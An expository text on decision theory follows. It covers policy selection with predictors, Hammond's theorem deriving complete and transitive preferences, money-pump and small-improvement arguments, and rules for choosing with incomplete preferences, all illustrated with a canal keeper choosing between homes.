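Leaving moves open can also change what a theory predicts. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two players toss a coin for the right to divide two dollars. The winner can split the money equally or demand all of it. If the winner demands all of it, the loser can object, and then neither gets anything. Milchtaich then adds another coin toss that doesn't affect the payoffs, and a third person who collects whatever the two players forfeit. If the players cannot randomise their choices, the third person gets nothing in every equilibrium, but has a positive expected payoff in one polyequilibrium.

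Such differences have limits. Milchtaich proves that if a finite game where players see all earlier moves has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, every subgame perfect polyequilibrium contains it. Any prediction of such a polyequilibrium must therefore also hold in that equilibrium. The set of all strategies is always a polyequilibrium too, but it predicts only what the rules of the game already guarantee.

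Milchtaich offers polyequilibrium for prediction, not advice, because there is no general sense in which players could play a whole set of strategies. Someone who only wants to forecast the game can leave the second player's choice blank when leaving gives the first player a payoff of 3. But if the first player stays by mistake, the second player still has to choose, and the polyequilibrium gives no guidance.

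### Predictors and policies

When a predictor is involved, an agent's response to a situation can matter even if the agent never sees that situation. Suppose an agent sees two transparent boxes and can take either both or only the large one. The small box contains $1,000, and the large box contains either $1 million or nothing. A perfect predictor has already determined what the agent would do on seeing $1 million in the large box. If the agent would take only the large box, the predictor put the million in. If the agent would take both, the predictor left the large box empty.

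| Response if the large box is full | Response if it is empty | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take both | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty box | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | Empty box | $0 |

An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it, because the predictor foresees that choice and leaves the box empty. Rubinstein's objection does not apply here, because the agent's response to a full box is a fact about the agent, not just somebody else's belief.

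If the agent's procedure has no instruction for finding the box full, the result depends on how the predictor treats such gaps. A predictor who fills the box only for procedures with an explicit instruction to leave the $1,000 would keep it empty. A predictor who foresees what the agent would actually do, perhaps out of habit or panic, would base the decision on that behavior. The agent could then still get the million, but only by luck.

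One response to such problems is to choose a whole policy in advance and then follow it. The formula given earlier for the expected utility of a policy π assumed that the policy does not affect which situations arise. With a predictor, the probability of a situation depends on the policy, so the formula becomes

EU(π) = p(x₁ | π)·u(x₁, π(x₁)) + … + p(xₙ | π)·u(xₙ, π(xₙ)),

where p(x | π) is the probability that an agent with policy π will meet situation x. The agent's response to a situation can now be the reason that the situation has probability zero.

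The predictor doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose it is right 99% of the time, and the agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when the large box is full has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. A policy of always taking both has an expected payoff of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. With these amounts, the policy of leaving the $1,000 does better even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time.

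Soares and Fallenstein regard policy selection as one of two ideas that could lead to a better decision theory. They also discuss a game in which the best choice depends on whether it determines one program's action or both. Two identical programs play once, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A programmer who writes the code that both copies will run should make it cooperate, since the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each. But someone who can alter one program after the copying should make it defect, since it then gets 1 more whatever the other program does.

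Choosing a policy in advance can conflict with subgame perfection. Suppose the newcomer reads the family's policy correctly with probability r, and enters only if it concludes that the family would share. The family's expected payoff is 2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1 from a policy of fighting and r + 2(1 − r) = 2 − r from a policy of sharing, so fighting is better if r is more than three quarters. At r = 0.9, the payoffs are 1.7 and 1.1. But one time in ten the newcomer misreads a fighting policy and enters, and the family must then fight a price war that leaves it 2 units worse off than sharing would.

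Critics of policy selection say that the family should share in that case. The newcomer has already opened, so fighting can no longer keep anyone out. Similarly, a person looking at a full box can take the extra $1,000 without making the million disappear. On this view, it may be rational to want a policy, or even to take a pill that instills it, even if it isn't rational to do everything the policy requires. Defenders answer that a family that would share after a misreading has a policy of sharing, and that a newcomer who reads policies well will usually find that out.

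Both sides can agree that a family able to sign a binding contract beforehand should do so if the newcomer is likely enough to learn of it. The penalty then gives the family a reason to fight. The two sides disagree about a family that made a plan, signed nothing, and now has a competitor across the water.

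## From a choice in every situation to a complete ranking

A canal keeper who cannot compare a flood with a drained canal can still follow a sheet that gives an instruction for every reading. Many economists would say that a keeper who does so has ranked the two disasters, because they think a preference is just a disposition to choose. If they are right, anyone whose procedure covers every choice between two options has complete preferences.

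### Ranking by choosing

The argument starts from a choice function, a rule that returns a non-empty set C(F) of acceptable options from any finite set F. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) sets up such a rule by dividing the available consequences into regrettable and acceptable ones, and requires that at least one be acceptable. He then counts x as at least as good as y if x is acceptable when x and y are the only options.

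| Acceptable from x and y | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Only x | The agent prefers x |
| Only y | The agent prefers y |
| Both | The agent is indifferent |

A pair would be unranked only if neither option were acceptable, which the rule never allows. Hammond supports this condition by quoting the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that "Abstention from a decision cannot exist", which is also where the forced-choice argument began. By this definition, even a keeper who decides which options are acceptable by throwing darts has complete preferences.

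Whether this matters depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness holds automatically if preferences merely represent choices and a choice is inevitable. But most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgment that explains a choice. On their view, we can learn from the darts what the keeper will do, but not which disaster the keeper thinks is worse.

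The definition also allows circular preferences, like those of the money-pump victim described earlier, because they still settle every pair. For a ranking in the ordinary sense, the preferences must also be transitive.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose the keeper is about to retire, and the canal company offers a choice between a cottage by the towpath and a narrowboat. The keeper finds neither better and would accept either. An indifferent keeper would do the same, so an observer can't tell from this one choice whether the keeper is indifferent or finds the two homes incomparable.

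The observer could learn more from Savage's small-bonus test, using a new stove for the cottage as the bonus. A+ is the cottage with the stove, A is the cottage without it, and B is the boat. Both keepers think a stove is worth having.

| Options | An indifferent keeper accepts | A keeper who finds the homes incomparable accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ | A+ |
| A and B | Both | Both |
| A+ and B | A+ | Both |

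Adding a stove to one option may not settle the choice for a keeper who is torn between a garden and a life on the water. Philosophers use such cases to argue that preferences can be incomplete, and they call this the small-improvement argument.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) treats this resistance to small changes as the mark of incomparability. Without such a difference, the distinction between incomparability and indifference would have little practical importance, since an agent with complete preferences could replace every indifference with incomparability and be no easier to exploit. Gustafsson also assumes that the resistance is symmetrical. If a slightly worse cottage is still incomparable with the boat, the original cottage should also be incomparable with a slightly worse boat.

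Under the definition from the previous table, the keeper who can't compare the homes counts as indifferent between A+ and B and between B and A, but as preferring A+ to A. These preferences are complete but not transitive, because A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A+, but A is not at least as good as A+. Under this definition, incomparability shows up as a failure of transitivity, so an argument against this keeper has to show why choices must be transitive.

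The same pattern can arise without incomparability. In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone with a sweet tooth can taste the difference between one and three lumps of sugar in a cup of coffee, but not between one and two or between two and three. This person prefers three lumps to one but is indifferent between the cups in each of the other pairs. If A+ is the cup with three lumps, B the cup with two, and A the cup with one, the choices match the last column of the table. The test can therefore rule out ordinary indifference, but it can't show that two options are incomparable unless something else rules out indifference that isn't transitive.

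In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They also conclude that the arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the preferences are complete. For example, if the keeper finds home B incomparable to both A and A+, and all three are on offer, the keeper can reject A because A+ is better, and take either A+ or B.

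### Hammond's theorem

That solution works when the keeper makes a single choice. Hammond's 1988 theorem concerns choices made in stages. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) restates the theorem and explains its purpose, which is to prove that behaviour must reveal a preference ordering rather than assume that one exists.

The theorem is about decision trees. A decision tree is a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes, and every path through it ends in a consequence. For a tree T, let F(T) be the set of results that the agent could bring about by following some plan. In a tree with chance branches, each result is a lottery, meaning a list of consequences with their probabilities. Let Φ(T) be the set of results that the agent could reach by making only acceptable choices. The theorem has five premises, if we count two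 that Hammond builds into the framework:

- At each decision point n in each tree T, the agent's rule gives a non-empty set β(T, n) of acceptable moves.
- The rule applies to every logically possible finite tree whose consequences come from a given set.
- The rule is consistent in subtrees. If T(n) is the part of T that starts at point n, then β(T(n), m) = β(T, m) for every decision point m in that part. The agent chooses as if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
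- Only consequences matter. If F(T) = F(T′), then Φ(T) = Φ(T′), however differently the two trees branch.
- Every chance branch has a probability above zero. The theorist prunes any branch with probability zero, along with everything that follows it.

From these premises, Hammond derives a complete and transitive ranking. The acceptable results from any finite set are exactly those that are at least as good as every other result in the set. The ranking also satisfies independence, which means that for any probability α above zero, p is at least as good as q if and only if a lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise is at least as good as the same lottery with q in place of p. Conversely, an agent that maximises any ranking with these properties satisfies the premises.

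The ranking can be derived without probabilities. Hammond notes in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* that completeness and transitivity follow even for trees that contain only choices and sure consequences. Deriving independence requires chance branches, and deriving expected utility also requires the premise that acceptable behaviour varies continuously with the probabilities.

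Without the ban on zero probabilities, an agent would have to be indifferent between all lotteries, which Hammond calls an unacceptably strong conclusion. As with the keeper's policies, what the agent would do in a branch with probability zero makes no difference to a plan's results. If that branch leads to a choice between lotteries p and q, an agent who considers only consequences has no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other. To be consistent, the agent would then have to be indifferent between p and q when offered that choice on its own. Since p and q could be any lotteries, the same would be true of every pair.

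The theorem therefore does not cover readings that the keeper is certain will never occur. In the 2022 version, Hammond accepts the consequence that, under some further assumptions, a rational agent gives every state in the model a positive probability. Selten's small mistakes similarly gave every situation in a game a positive probability.

### Why the ranking is transitive

The short definition already made every pair comparable, so the new result is transitivity. The proof has two steps, both using a tree in which the agent first decides whether to take z and, if it turns z down, chooses between x and y.

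Suppose x is acceptable when x, y and z are all available. The tree offers the same three consequences, so some sequence of acceptable moves must lead to x, which requires x to be acceptable at the second choice. By consistency, x is then acceptable when x and y are the only options, which means that x is at least as good as y. If y is also at least as good as x, then y is acceptable at the second choice. Some sequence of acceptable moves then leads to y, so y must be acceptable when all three are available.

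Now suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. At least one of the three must be acceptable when all are available. If z is acceptable, so is y, because y is at least as good as z. If y is acceptable, so is x, because x is at least as good as y. So x is acceptable in all three cases, and is therefore at least as good as z.

The proof twice uses the requirement that the rule always returns something. This requirement makes the two options in each pair comparable. It also guarantees that at least one member of the set of three is acceptable, and the last step starts from that fact.

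### The tree with A+, A and B

The keeper who finds the cottage and the boat incomparable can face a two-step decision tree. The company first offers the cottage with the stove (A+). If the keeper declines, the company offers a choice between the cottage without the stove (A) and the boat (B).

The keeper may go on, because that can lead to the boat, which is no worse than A+. At the second choice, the keeper may take either home, because neither is better. But these two acceptable choices can leave the keeper in a cottage without a stove, even though one with a stove was available.

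If the company had offered all three homes at once, the keeper would have rejected A and accepted A+ or B. The same consequences are available in both cases, but different ones are acceptable, so the keeper has violated the premise that only consequences matter.

The keeper could try to avoid this by refusing A at the second choice. But A is acceptable when the company offers only A and B from the start, so refusing it here would violate consistency. The keeper could also take A+ at once and refuse to go on, but would then have to reject B when all three homes are on offer together, which causes a problem in another tree.

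No rule for the three-way choice can work. The table lists three trees with the same available consequences and what each implies, given the keeper's choices from pairs.

| First choice | Choice after going on | What follows when all three are available |
|---|---|---|
| Take B or go on | A+ or A | A is not acceptable |
| Take A+ or go on | A or B | B is acceptable only if A is |
| Take A or go on | A+ or B | A+ is acceptable only if B is |

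In the tree that starts with B, the keeper would never take A over A+, which rules out A. The tree that starts with A+ then rules out B, because any acceptable route to B would make A acceptable too. The tree that starts with A rules out A+ for the same reason, so the rule has no option left to return.

If the keeper's rule were allowed to give no answer when all three homes are available, these trees would produce no contradiction. Requiring an answer in every situation therefore helps rule out incomparability, but only together with consistency and the premise about consequences. Someone who accepts this requirement can still reject the ranking by denying either of the other two assumptions.

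### The same tree as a series of trades

Suppose instead that the keeper already owns the cottage with the stove. A trader offers the boat in exchange for both, and the keeper accepts because the boat is no worse. The trader then offers to swap the cottage, without the stove, for the boat. The keeper accepts again because the cottage is no worse than the boat, and so loses the stove and gets nothing in return.

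This is the simplest version of the money pump for completeness. Gustafsson concedes that it is a poor way to exploit people, because the keeper never has to accept. If the keeper holds on to the boat, the trader has only exchanged a boat for a cottage.

Gustafsson nevertheless argues that the first trade is irrational. It is irrational to make both trades knowingly, since the keeper could have kept the stove. If a series of choices is irrational and the preferences behind it are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. The second trade isn't irrational, because by then the stove is gone and the keeper has no preference between the homes that remain, so the first must be. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so the first trade is irrational even if the keeper then keeps the boat.

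Under the resulting rule of precaution, an agent should not give up an option for a later choice that could leave it with a worse version of that option, unless the later choice also offers something better than the worse version. Gustafsson uses this rule to construct a money pump in which the keeper is required to pay. In the following version, the keeper owns the cottage, and a difference of a pound or two doesn't settle how it compares with the boat.

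| Offer | If the keeper accepts | If the keeper refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cottage, £1 poorer | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Cottage, £2 poorer | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Boat | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Boat, £1 poorer | Keeps the cottage for free |

The argument works backwards from offer 4, which the keeper might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave the keeper with the boat and £1 poorer, and could not lead to anything better than the boat, so the keeper should accept offer 3. At offer 2, the keeper is then choosing between the boat and the cottage with a loss of £2, and again might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave the keeper with the cottage and a loss of £2, and could not lead to anything better than the cottage with a loss of £1. So the keeper should accept offer 1 and pay £1 for the cottage, even though refusing all four offers would secure it for free.

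One reply is that the keeper should just refuse all four offers. None of these refusals goes against a preference, and a keeper who is certain to refuse offer 4 takes no risk by refusing offer 3. Gustafsson answers that the argument for precaution doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. But this makes the rule harder to accept, because it requires the keeper to pay for protection against a choice that the keeper controls and doesn't intend to make. Gustafsson recognises that the argument would fail if the keeper's habit of refusing also made it irrational to accept offer 4, because what is rational at the last step would then depend on something other than the options still available.

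Gustafsson points out that the money-pump argument's rule against paying for what one could keep for free is weaker than Hammond's assumption about consequences, which requires an agent to follow a plan exactly when it would choose that plan's result directly. But the money-pump argument needs additional premises to reach the same conclusion. Gustafsson lists ten, including that such a series of offers is possible.

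### Trees that nobody will face

The three trees with A+, A and B cause a contradiction because one rule has to cover all of them. A real keeper would probably get at most one offer of a home, and would never go through the same offers in three different orders. The second premise still requires an answer for each tree. Hammond defends this requirement by arguing that a theory with a restricted domain couldn't handle some problems that might arise, and that a complete theory should cover hypothetical problems anyway.

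Gustafsson gives another reason to ignore how likely a tree is to arise: there is no "rational luck". A person's preferences shouldn't count as rational just because no trader has turned up to exploit them. If the question is whether the preferences are rational, this answers the objection that money pumps are rare. It is a weaker reason for a keeper to spend time working out a ranking, since the keeper may never lose anything without one.

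Some trees are impossible, which is a more serious problem for the theorem. Hammond allows consequences to include anything relevant to a decision, such as violated rights or broken resolutions, and admits that this can make it a tautology that only consequences matter. Suppose the keeper would be ashamed to end up in the plain cottage after turning down the one with the stove. "The cottage after turning down the stove" is then a separate consequence, and the keeper may take the boat to avoid it without violating any premise in that tree. But the domain must now include trees that offer this consequence to someone who was never offered the stove, and no such tree can exist.

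Gustafsson responds to this kind of difficulty by treating outcomes as the same unless it is rational to care about the difference. In John Broome's example, a person chooses between staying at home, going to Rome and going mountaineering. Staying at home seems cowardly if the only alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. Gustafsson thinks the person can rationally care about being a coward but not about which alternatives were available, and trees can include cowardice in an outcome. The keeper's defence then depends on whether it is rational to care about having turned down a stove, and the theorem does not show whether it is.

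All of these trees must also be finite models that somebody could in principle write down. Hammond recognises that even a rational agent has to analyse its decisions with a limited tree, and he leaves events outside the tree for later work.

### Whether the past can matter

Hammond calls consistency in subtrees "almost tautological". Once the agent reaches a decision point, only the rest of the tree lies ahead, so an earlier recommendation does not bind the agent unless they made a resolution and breaking it would itself count as a consequence. The condition works like subgame perfection for a single player.

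A critic can agree that the keeper can't get the stove back and still say that turning it down is relevant. Gustafsson considers an agent who reasons at the second choice that the first must have been rational. The agent therefore takes the boat, because turning down the stove only to accept the plain cottage would have been irrational. Gustafsson rejects this reasoning as attention to a sunk cost. But people usually criticise attention to sunk costs because it makes someone choose a worse option, such as finishing a bad meal because it was expensive. The keeper has no preference between the boat and the plain cottage, so neither is a worse option by the keeper's own standards, even if the past decides between them. Rules that use the past this way can avoid the pump without ranking the two homes.

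Gustafsson discusses a related objection from Thoma. It makes sense for an agent to ignore the past, and to predict its later choices on that basis, if it aims at each moment to get the best of what is still open. If it aims instead to do well by its preferences over everything that was open at the start, it makes sense to judge whole plans by their results. Neither aim alone supports both ways of reasoning. In the keeper's tree, the first aim permits the plain cottage at the second choice, while the second aim rules it out because A+ was available at the start. Gustafsson replies that the two standards never conflict for agents who maximise expected utility, so an agent who has to violate one of them is irrational. Here Gustafsson assumes that both standards bind the agent, which someone with Thoma's objection would question.

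The chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (2012) similarly argues that Hammond appeals to a single principle about consequences but applies it in a way that brings in a framework closely related to one built from four separate conditions on choice over time. Someone can therefore agree that acts should be judged by their consequences and still reject part of that framework.

### Behaviour and deliberation

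Even if every premise is true, the theorem describes what an agent does. In August 2026, Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a summary of Hammond's theorems on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Anthony DiGiovanni objected that the result shows only that an observer can represent an agent's behaviour as if its preferences were complete. DiGiovanni wanted to know whether agents should have complete preferences when they compare their options in order to decide. (DiGiovanni's own doubts about completeness come from possibilities that nobody has thought of.)

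Grilo agreed and quoted an explanation by the AI model Claude. Claude wrote that because the rule always accepts at least one option, it gives an answer for every pair of options. But if the rule accepts both, the theorem counts them as equally good. An agent who found them incomparable and picked arbitrarily would behave the same way, so the theorem can't distinguish "equally good" from "not comparable".

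This is correct for a single pair, but it understates what the theorem excludes. Suppose a keeper treats both A+ and A as incomparable with B, and accepts either option whenever two are incomparable. This keeper behaves differently from an indifferent one and violates the premises in the trees above. The theorem therefore restricts how an agent with incomparable options can behave, but it does not require the agent to stop finding them incomparable.

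For example, the keeper could write "cottage with stove, cottage, boat" in a notebook and always choose whichever available home comes first. This rule satisfies every premise in decision trees without chance nodes. An observer would conclude that the keeper prefers the cottage to the boat, even though the keeper still couldn't say which is better. Five complete rankings put the cottage with a stove above the cottage without one, since the boat can go above both, between them, below both, or level with either. The keeper's judgments don't support any of these rankings over the others.

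Such a notebook gives the keeper an answer in every situation, and its order is transitive. If the arguments for consistency succeed, the keeper also has a reason to stick to one order. But the strong form of the demand requires adequate reason for the option chosen, and the keeper has no reason to put the cottage above the boat rather than below it. A defender of the notebook could say that none is needed, just as an agent needs no reason to choose one of two tied options over the other. However, a small improvement would break a tie, while even a new stove would leave the keeper undecided without the notebook.

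Gustafsson suggests a way to understand completeness that brings it closer to deliberation. An agent needs a method that would rank any two options if it compared them, not a stored opinion about every pair, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. This answers the objection that no mind could hold so many rankings. But it doesn't help a keeper who has carefully compared the cottage with the boat more than once without reaching a ranking.

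Hammond acknowledges that the arguments "do not really justify" Bayesian rationality, the view that agents should maximise expected utility using their own probabilities. He thinks they show that anyone who proposes an alternative must explain how to make a sequence of decisions as well as a single one.

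## Choosing without a complete ranking

Hammond's challenge applies to anyone who drops the completeness axiom, as some economists did long ago. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory without assuming that an agent can compare every pair of alternatives. In a passage that Duarte (2026) quotes in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. The other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a norm.

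Rejecting the axiom doesn't settle how to choose between options that can't be compared. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, complain that orthodox theory treats people who can't compare two goods as irrational and so gives them no advice. The retiring keeper, who can't compare a cottage with a boat, still has to move out. The keeper can use any of several rules to choose without first ranking the two homes.

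### Options that nothing beats

The simplest rule, maximality, needs only a list of options and the agent's strict preferences. It accepts every option to which no other is preferred. If the options are the cottage with a stove (A+), the plain cottage (A) and the boat (B), the rule accepts A+ and B, and the keeper can toss a coin between them. With the coin toss, the rule gives an answer for every finite set of options, unless the agent's preferences run in a circle. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, milk to water and water to tea gets no answer when all four drinks are available, because they prefer some other drink to each one.

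Jeffrey's demand that preferences be coherently extendible excludes such circles. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no chain of "at least as good as" judgments that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay by Petersen, explains that preferences have a complete and transitive extension exactly when they meet this condition. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015) shows that a stricter rule, strong maximality, always accepts at least one option if and only if the same condition holds. An agent whose ranking could be completed can therefore be sure of having an acceptable option, even if it never completes the ranking.

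Under strong maximality, the agent first eliminates any option if they prefer another to it, and then any option they consider exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose the keeper thinks the boat is exactly as good as the plain cottage, but has never compared it with the cottage that has a stove. Ordinary maximality permits the boat, but strong maximality rules it out because the plain cottage has already been eliminated.

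A stricter rule can also leave some situations without an answer. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) describes an agent who chooses an option only if nothing on offer is preferred to it and it is preferred to something on offer. Under this rule, a keeper who can't compare homes A and B would put off choosing between them. If the company added A+, the keeper would take it, because the keeper prefers it to A. The model is meant to explain why people postpone decisions and why adding an inferior option can end the delay.

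Maximality satisfies the strong form of the demand only if "nothing available is better" is an adequate reason to choose something. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) says that someone torn between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona can pick arbitrarily. Picking arbitrarily seems inappropriate for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to decide whether to join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Wang thinks someone in that position should deliberate further, and may form a preference that way even without learning new facts.

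Maximality has a more practical problem when choices come in sequence. If the keeper applies it to one choice at a time, the keeper may turn down A+ for the chance of a boat and then accept A.

### Keeping the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, proposes a rule for agents who can't settle on one probability for each state. The agent has a set P of probability distributions, and prefers x to y if

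EU_p(x) > EU_p(y) for every p in P.

Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, under which the agent gives up the status quo only for something it prefers. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing the status quo as well as the agent's utilities and set of probabilities.

Suppose the water is high, no boat is waiting, and the keeper thinks the chance of a real fault is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. With the same utilities as before, opening the sluice is worth 70 if the chance is 0.3 and 50 if it is 0.5, while leaving it shut is worth 60. Neither option is better at both ends of the range, so if the sluice is already shut, the keeper leaves it shut. If the previous keeper left it open and these utilities still apply, the keeper leaves it open. But if an engineer inspects the machinery and narrows the range to between 0.3 and 0.38, opening is worth at least 62, so the keeper should open the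 sluice.

Bewley uses the rule to explain why people who disagree seldom bet with each other. If the keeper's range is 0.3 to 0.5 and a colleague's is 0.4 to 0.6, no odds make a bet on the fault look favourable to both. They would bet only if one person's lowest probability were above the other's highest.

The same idea works for incomparable tastes, with a set of utility functions in place of the set of probabilities. Duarte represents incomplete preferences similarly, counting one option as at least as good as another only when every utility function in the set agrees. A keeper who owns the cottage with the stove and follows Bewley's rule refuses to trade it for the boat, so the simple money pump never starts. Longer series of trades can't return the keeper to the original option either, because every accepted trade is an improvement by every utility function in the set.

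The rule gives less guidance when there is no status quo, as when a keeper with no home must choose between two new ones. It also leaves the choice open when two new options both beat the status quo but neither beats the other. Bewley accepts that the theory can't always predict what someone will do, and says that inertia is an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not required by it.

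*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that such an agent would do better to complete its preferences. In their example, two friends share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose that on 30 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 60 evenings they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. One friend or the other vetoes each swap. If they agreed beforehand to accept every swap from mushroom to anchovy and half the swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, they would still eat anchovy on 60 evenings, but would have pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other 30. Each friend's total utility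 would rise by 30.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such preferences has an incentive to bind itself to a more complete ranking, perhaps one it picks partly at random. They acknowledge that the friends might not find such a deal if they expected different offers. Their model also makes the friends short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract.

The example shows that judging one offer at a time can leave both friends worse off than another plan would. When an agent can foresee its options, Bewley also requires it to follow a plan that no other plan beats under every probability. This requirement can conflict with inertia. Bewley proves that some plan satisfies both if new options are independent of the rest of the agent's affairs. The pizza swaps are not independent, because one evening's gain makes up for another's loss. If the friends could not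 foresee the offers, they could not have worked out how many swaps to accept.

Failing to plan for an option can leave someone worse off even when the option is unlikely to appear. In one of Bewley's examples, someone borrows against a future income of 3 or 5 and puts the chance of the lower income between one sixth and one third. Borrowing 2 is a reasonable plan for someone who ignores a small chance that insurance will become available. If it does become available, this person will refuse it, because it looks like a bad deal if the chance of the lower income is one sixth. But planning to borrow slightly more and buy a little insurance if possible would have been better under every probability in the range, however small the chance of the offer.

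This result depends on the original plan being best only at the edge of the range. If that plan had been best for a probability below one third, and insurance were unlikely enough, planning to refuse the offer would have been rational. Bewley doesn't expect people to plan for everything, because they reach the limits of their imagination before the limits of their computing power. One version of inertia therefore applies to rough plans, which people abandon only when they see an improvement.

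### Remembering what was turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that an agent that has turned down an option should never choose anything it considers worse than that option. To follow this policy, the agent has to remember what it turned down, but it doesn't need a status quo.

In the tree with the three homes, the keeper may take A+ at once. If the keeper turns it down, the policy forbids A, because A is worse than A+, and only B, the boat, remains. The keeper therefore ends up with A+ or B, the same two homes that maximality permits when all three are offered together.

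The policy also protects the keeper in Gustafsson's series of four offers. After refusing to pay £1 for the cottage, the keeper can't pay £2 for it. After refusing the boat, the keeper can't accept the boat with a loss of £1, and so keeps the cottage for free. The policy allows paying £1 at the first offer, but a keeper who looks ahead can see that refusing every offer gets them the same cottage for free.

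Thornley argues that following the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. If it predicted its later choice correctly, it turned down X only because at least one of Y and Z was no worse than X. Suppose the policy now forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The agent would have to act against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, both Y and Z would be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned down X.

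The proof assumes that the agent knows in advance which options it will get. Suppose the keeper turns down A+ hoping to get the boat, but the boat burns, and the company can offer only the plain cottage or another with a leaking roof. Both are worse than A+, so the policy, read literally, forbids both. To cover every situation, the policy needs a further rule, such as ignoring the ban when it would rule out every option.

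The policy must also take the agent's history as an input. Two keepers offered the plain cottage or the boat may have to act differently because one once turned down a stove. If that keeper forgets, or a successor takes over without the records, the protection is lost. The record can be fairly short, though. A keeper who has turned down A+ doesn't need to remember turning down A as well, because anything worse than A is also worse than A+.

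This dependence on history violates Hammond's requirement of consistency in subtrees, and someone who thinks that only the remaining options matter will reject the policy for that reason. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over time. Bradley suggests that the link between preference and rational permission is subtler than people usually assume. Under Thornley's policy, for example, the keeper doesn't prefer the boat to the plain cottage but may no longer take the cottage.

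Petersen develops a related rule for whole plans. The agent finds the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that none of the others previously beat. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that an agent using this rule avoids sure losses and doesn't miss sure gains, even under uncertainty. If the agent re-evaluates its plans at each step, the proof assumes that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This assumption excludes Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills boxes according to what it expects the agent to choose. The proof doesn't need the assumption if the agent instead works backwards from the end of the decision tree.

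Petersen also considers whether such an agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. He compares it to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but going to the water was just as permissible at the start. The argument is less direct when the agent hasn't thought of some of its future options. Petersen analyses unforeseen decision trees without chance events. In these trees, the rule fills in no comparisons if no new options appear. If new options appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much the rule can fill in.

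### Completing the ranking when a choice is due

An agent can also leave its considered preferences incomplete and use a second, complete ranking to act. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) call a choice objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong.

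Their objective ranking is close to Bewley's: f is at least as good as g if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. When the agent has to choose, it compares the worst cases. Subjectively, f is at least as good as g if

min EU_p(f) ≥ min EU_p(g),

where each minimum is over the same set of probabilities. With a fault probability between 0.3 and 0.5, the lowest expected utility is 50 for opening the sluice and 60 for leaving it shut. The keeper should therefore want it shut, whichever position it is in now.

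Two principles connect the rankings. Consistency requires the second ranking to keep every judgment in the first. Caution applies when one option's result depends on the unknown state and the other's doesn't. The agent must then rank the option with the uncertain result no higher than the other, unless it is objectively at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues prove that these principles, together with some standard assumptions, lead to the worst-case rule.

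Caution is the more demanding principle, as they recognise. If the keeper's range ran from 0 to 0.41, opening the sluice would be worth between 59 and 100, but under the rule the keeper would still leave it shut for a sure 60. Without Caution, an agent could use a smaller set of probabilities, or just one from the range. Opening is worth 65 at a probability of 0.35 and 55 at 0.45, so two keepers with the same evidence could complete their rankings in opposite ways without either being wrong by the standard of subjective rationality.

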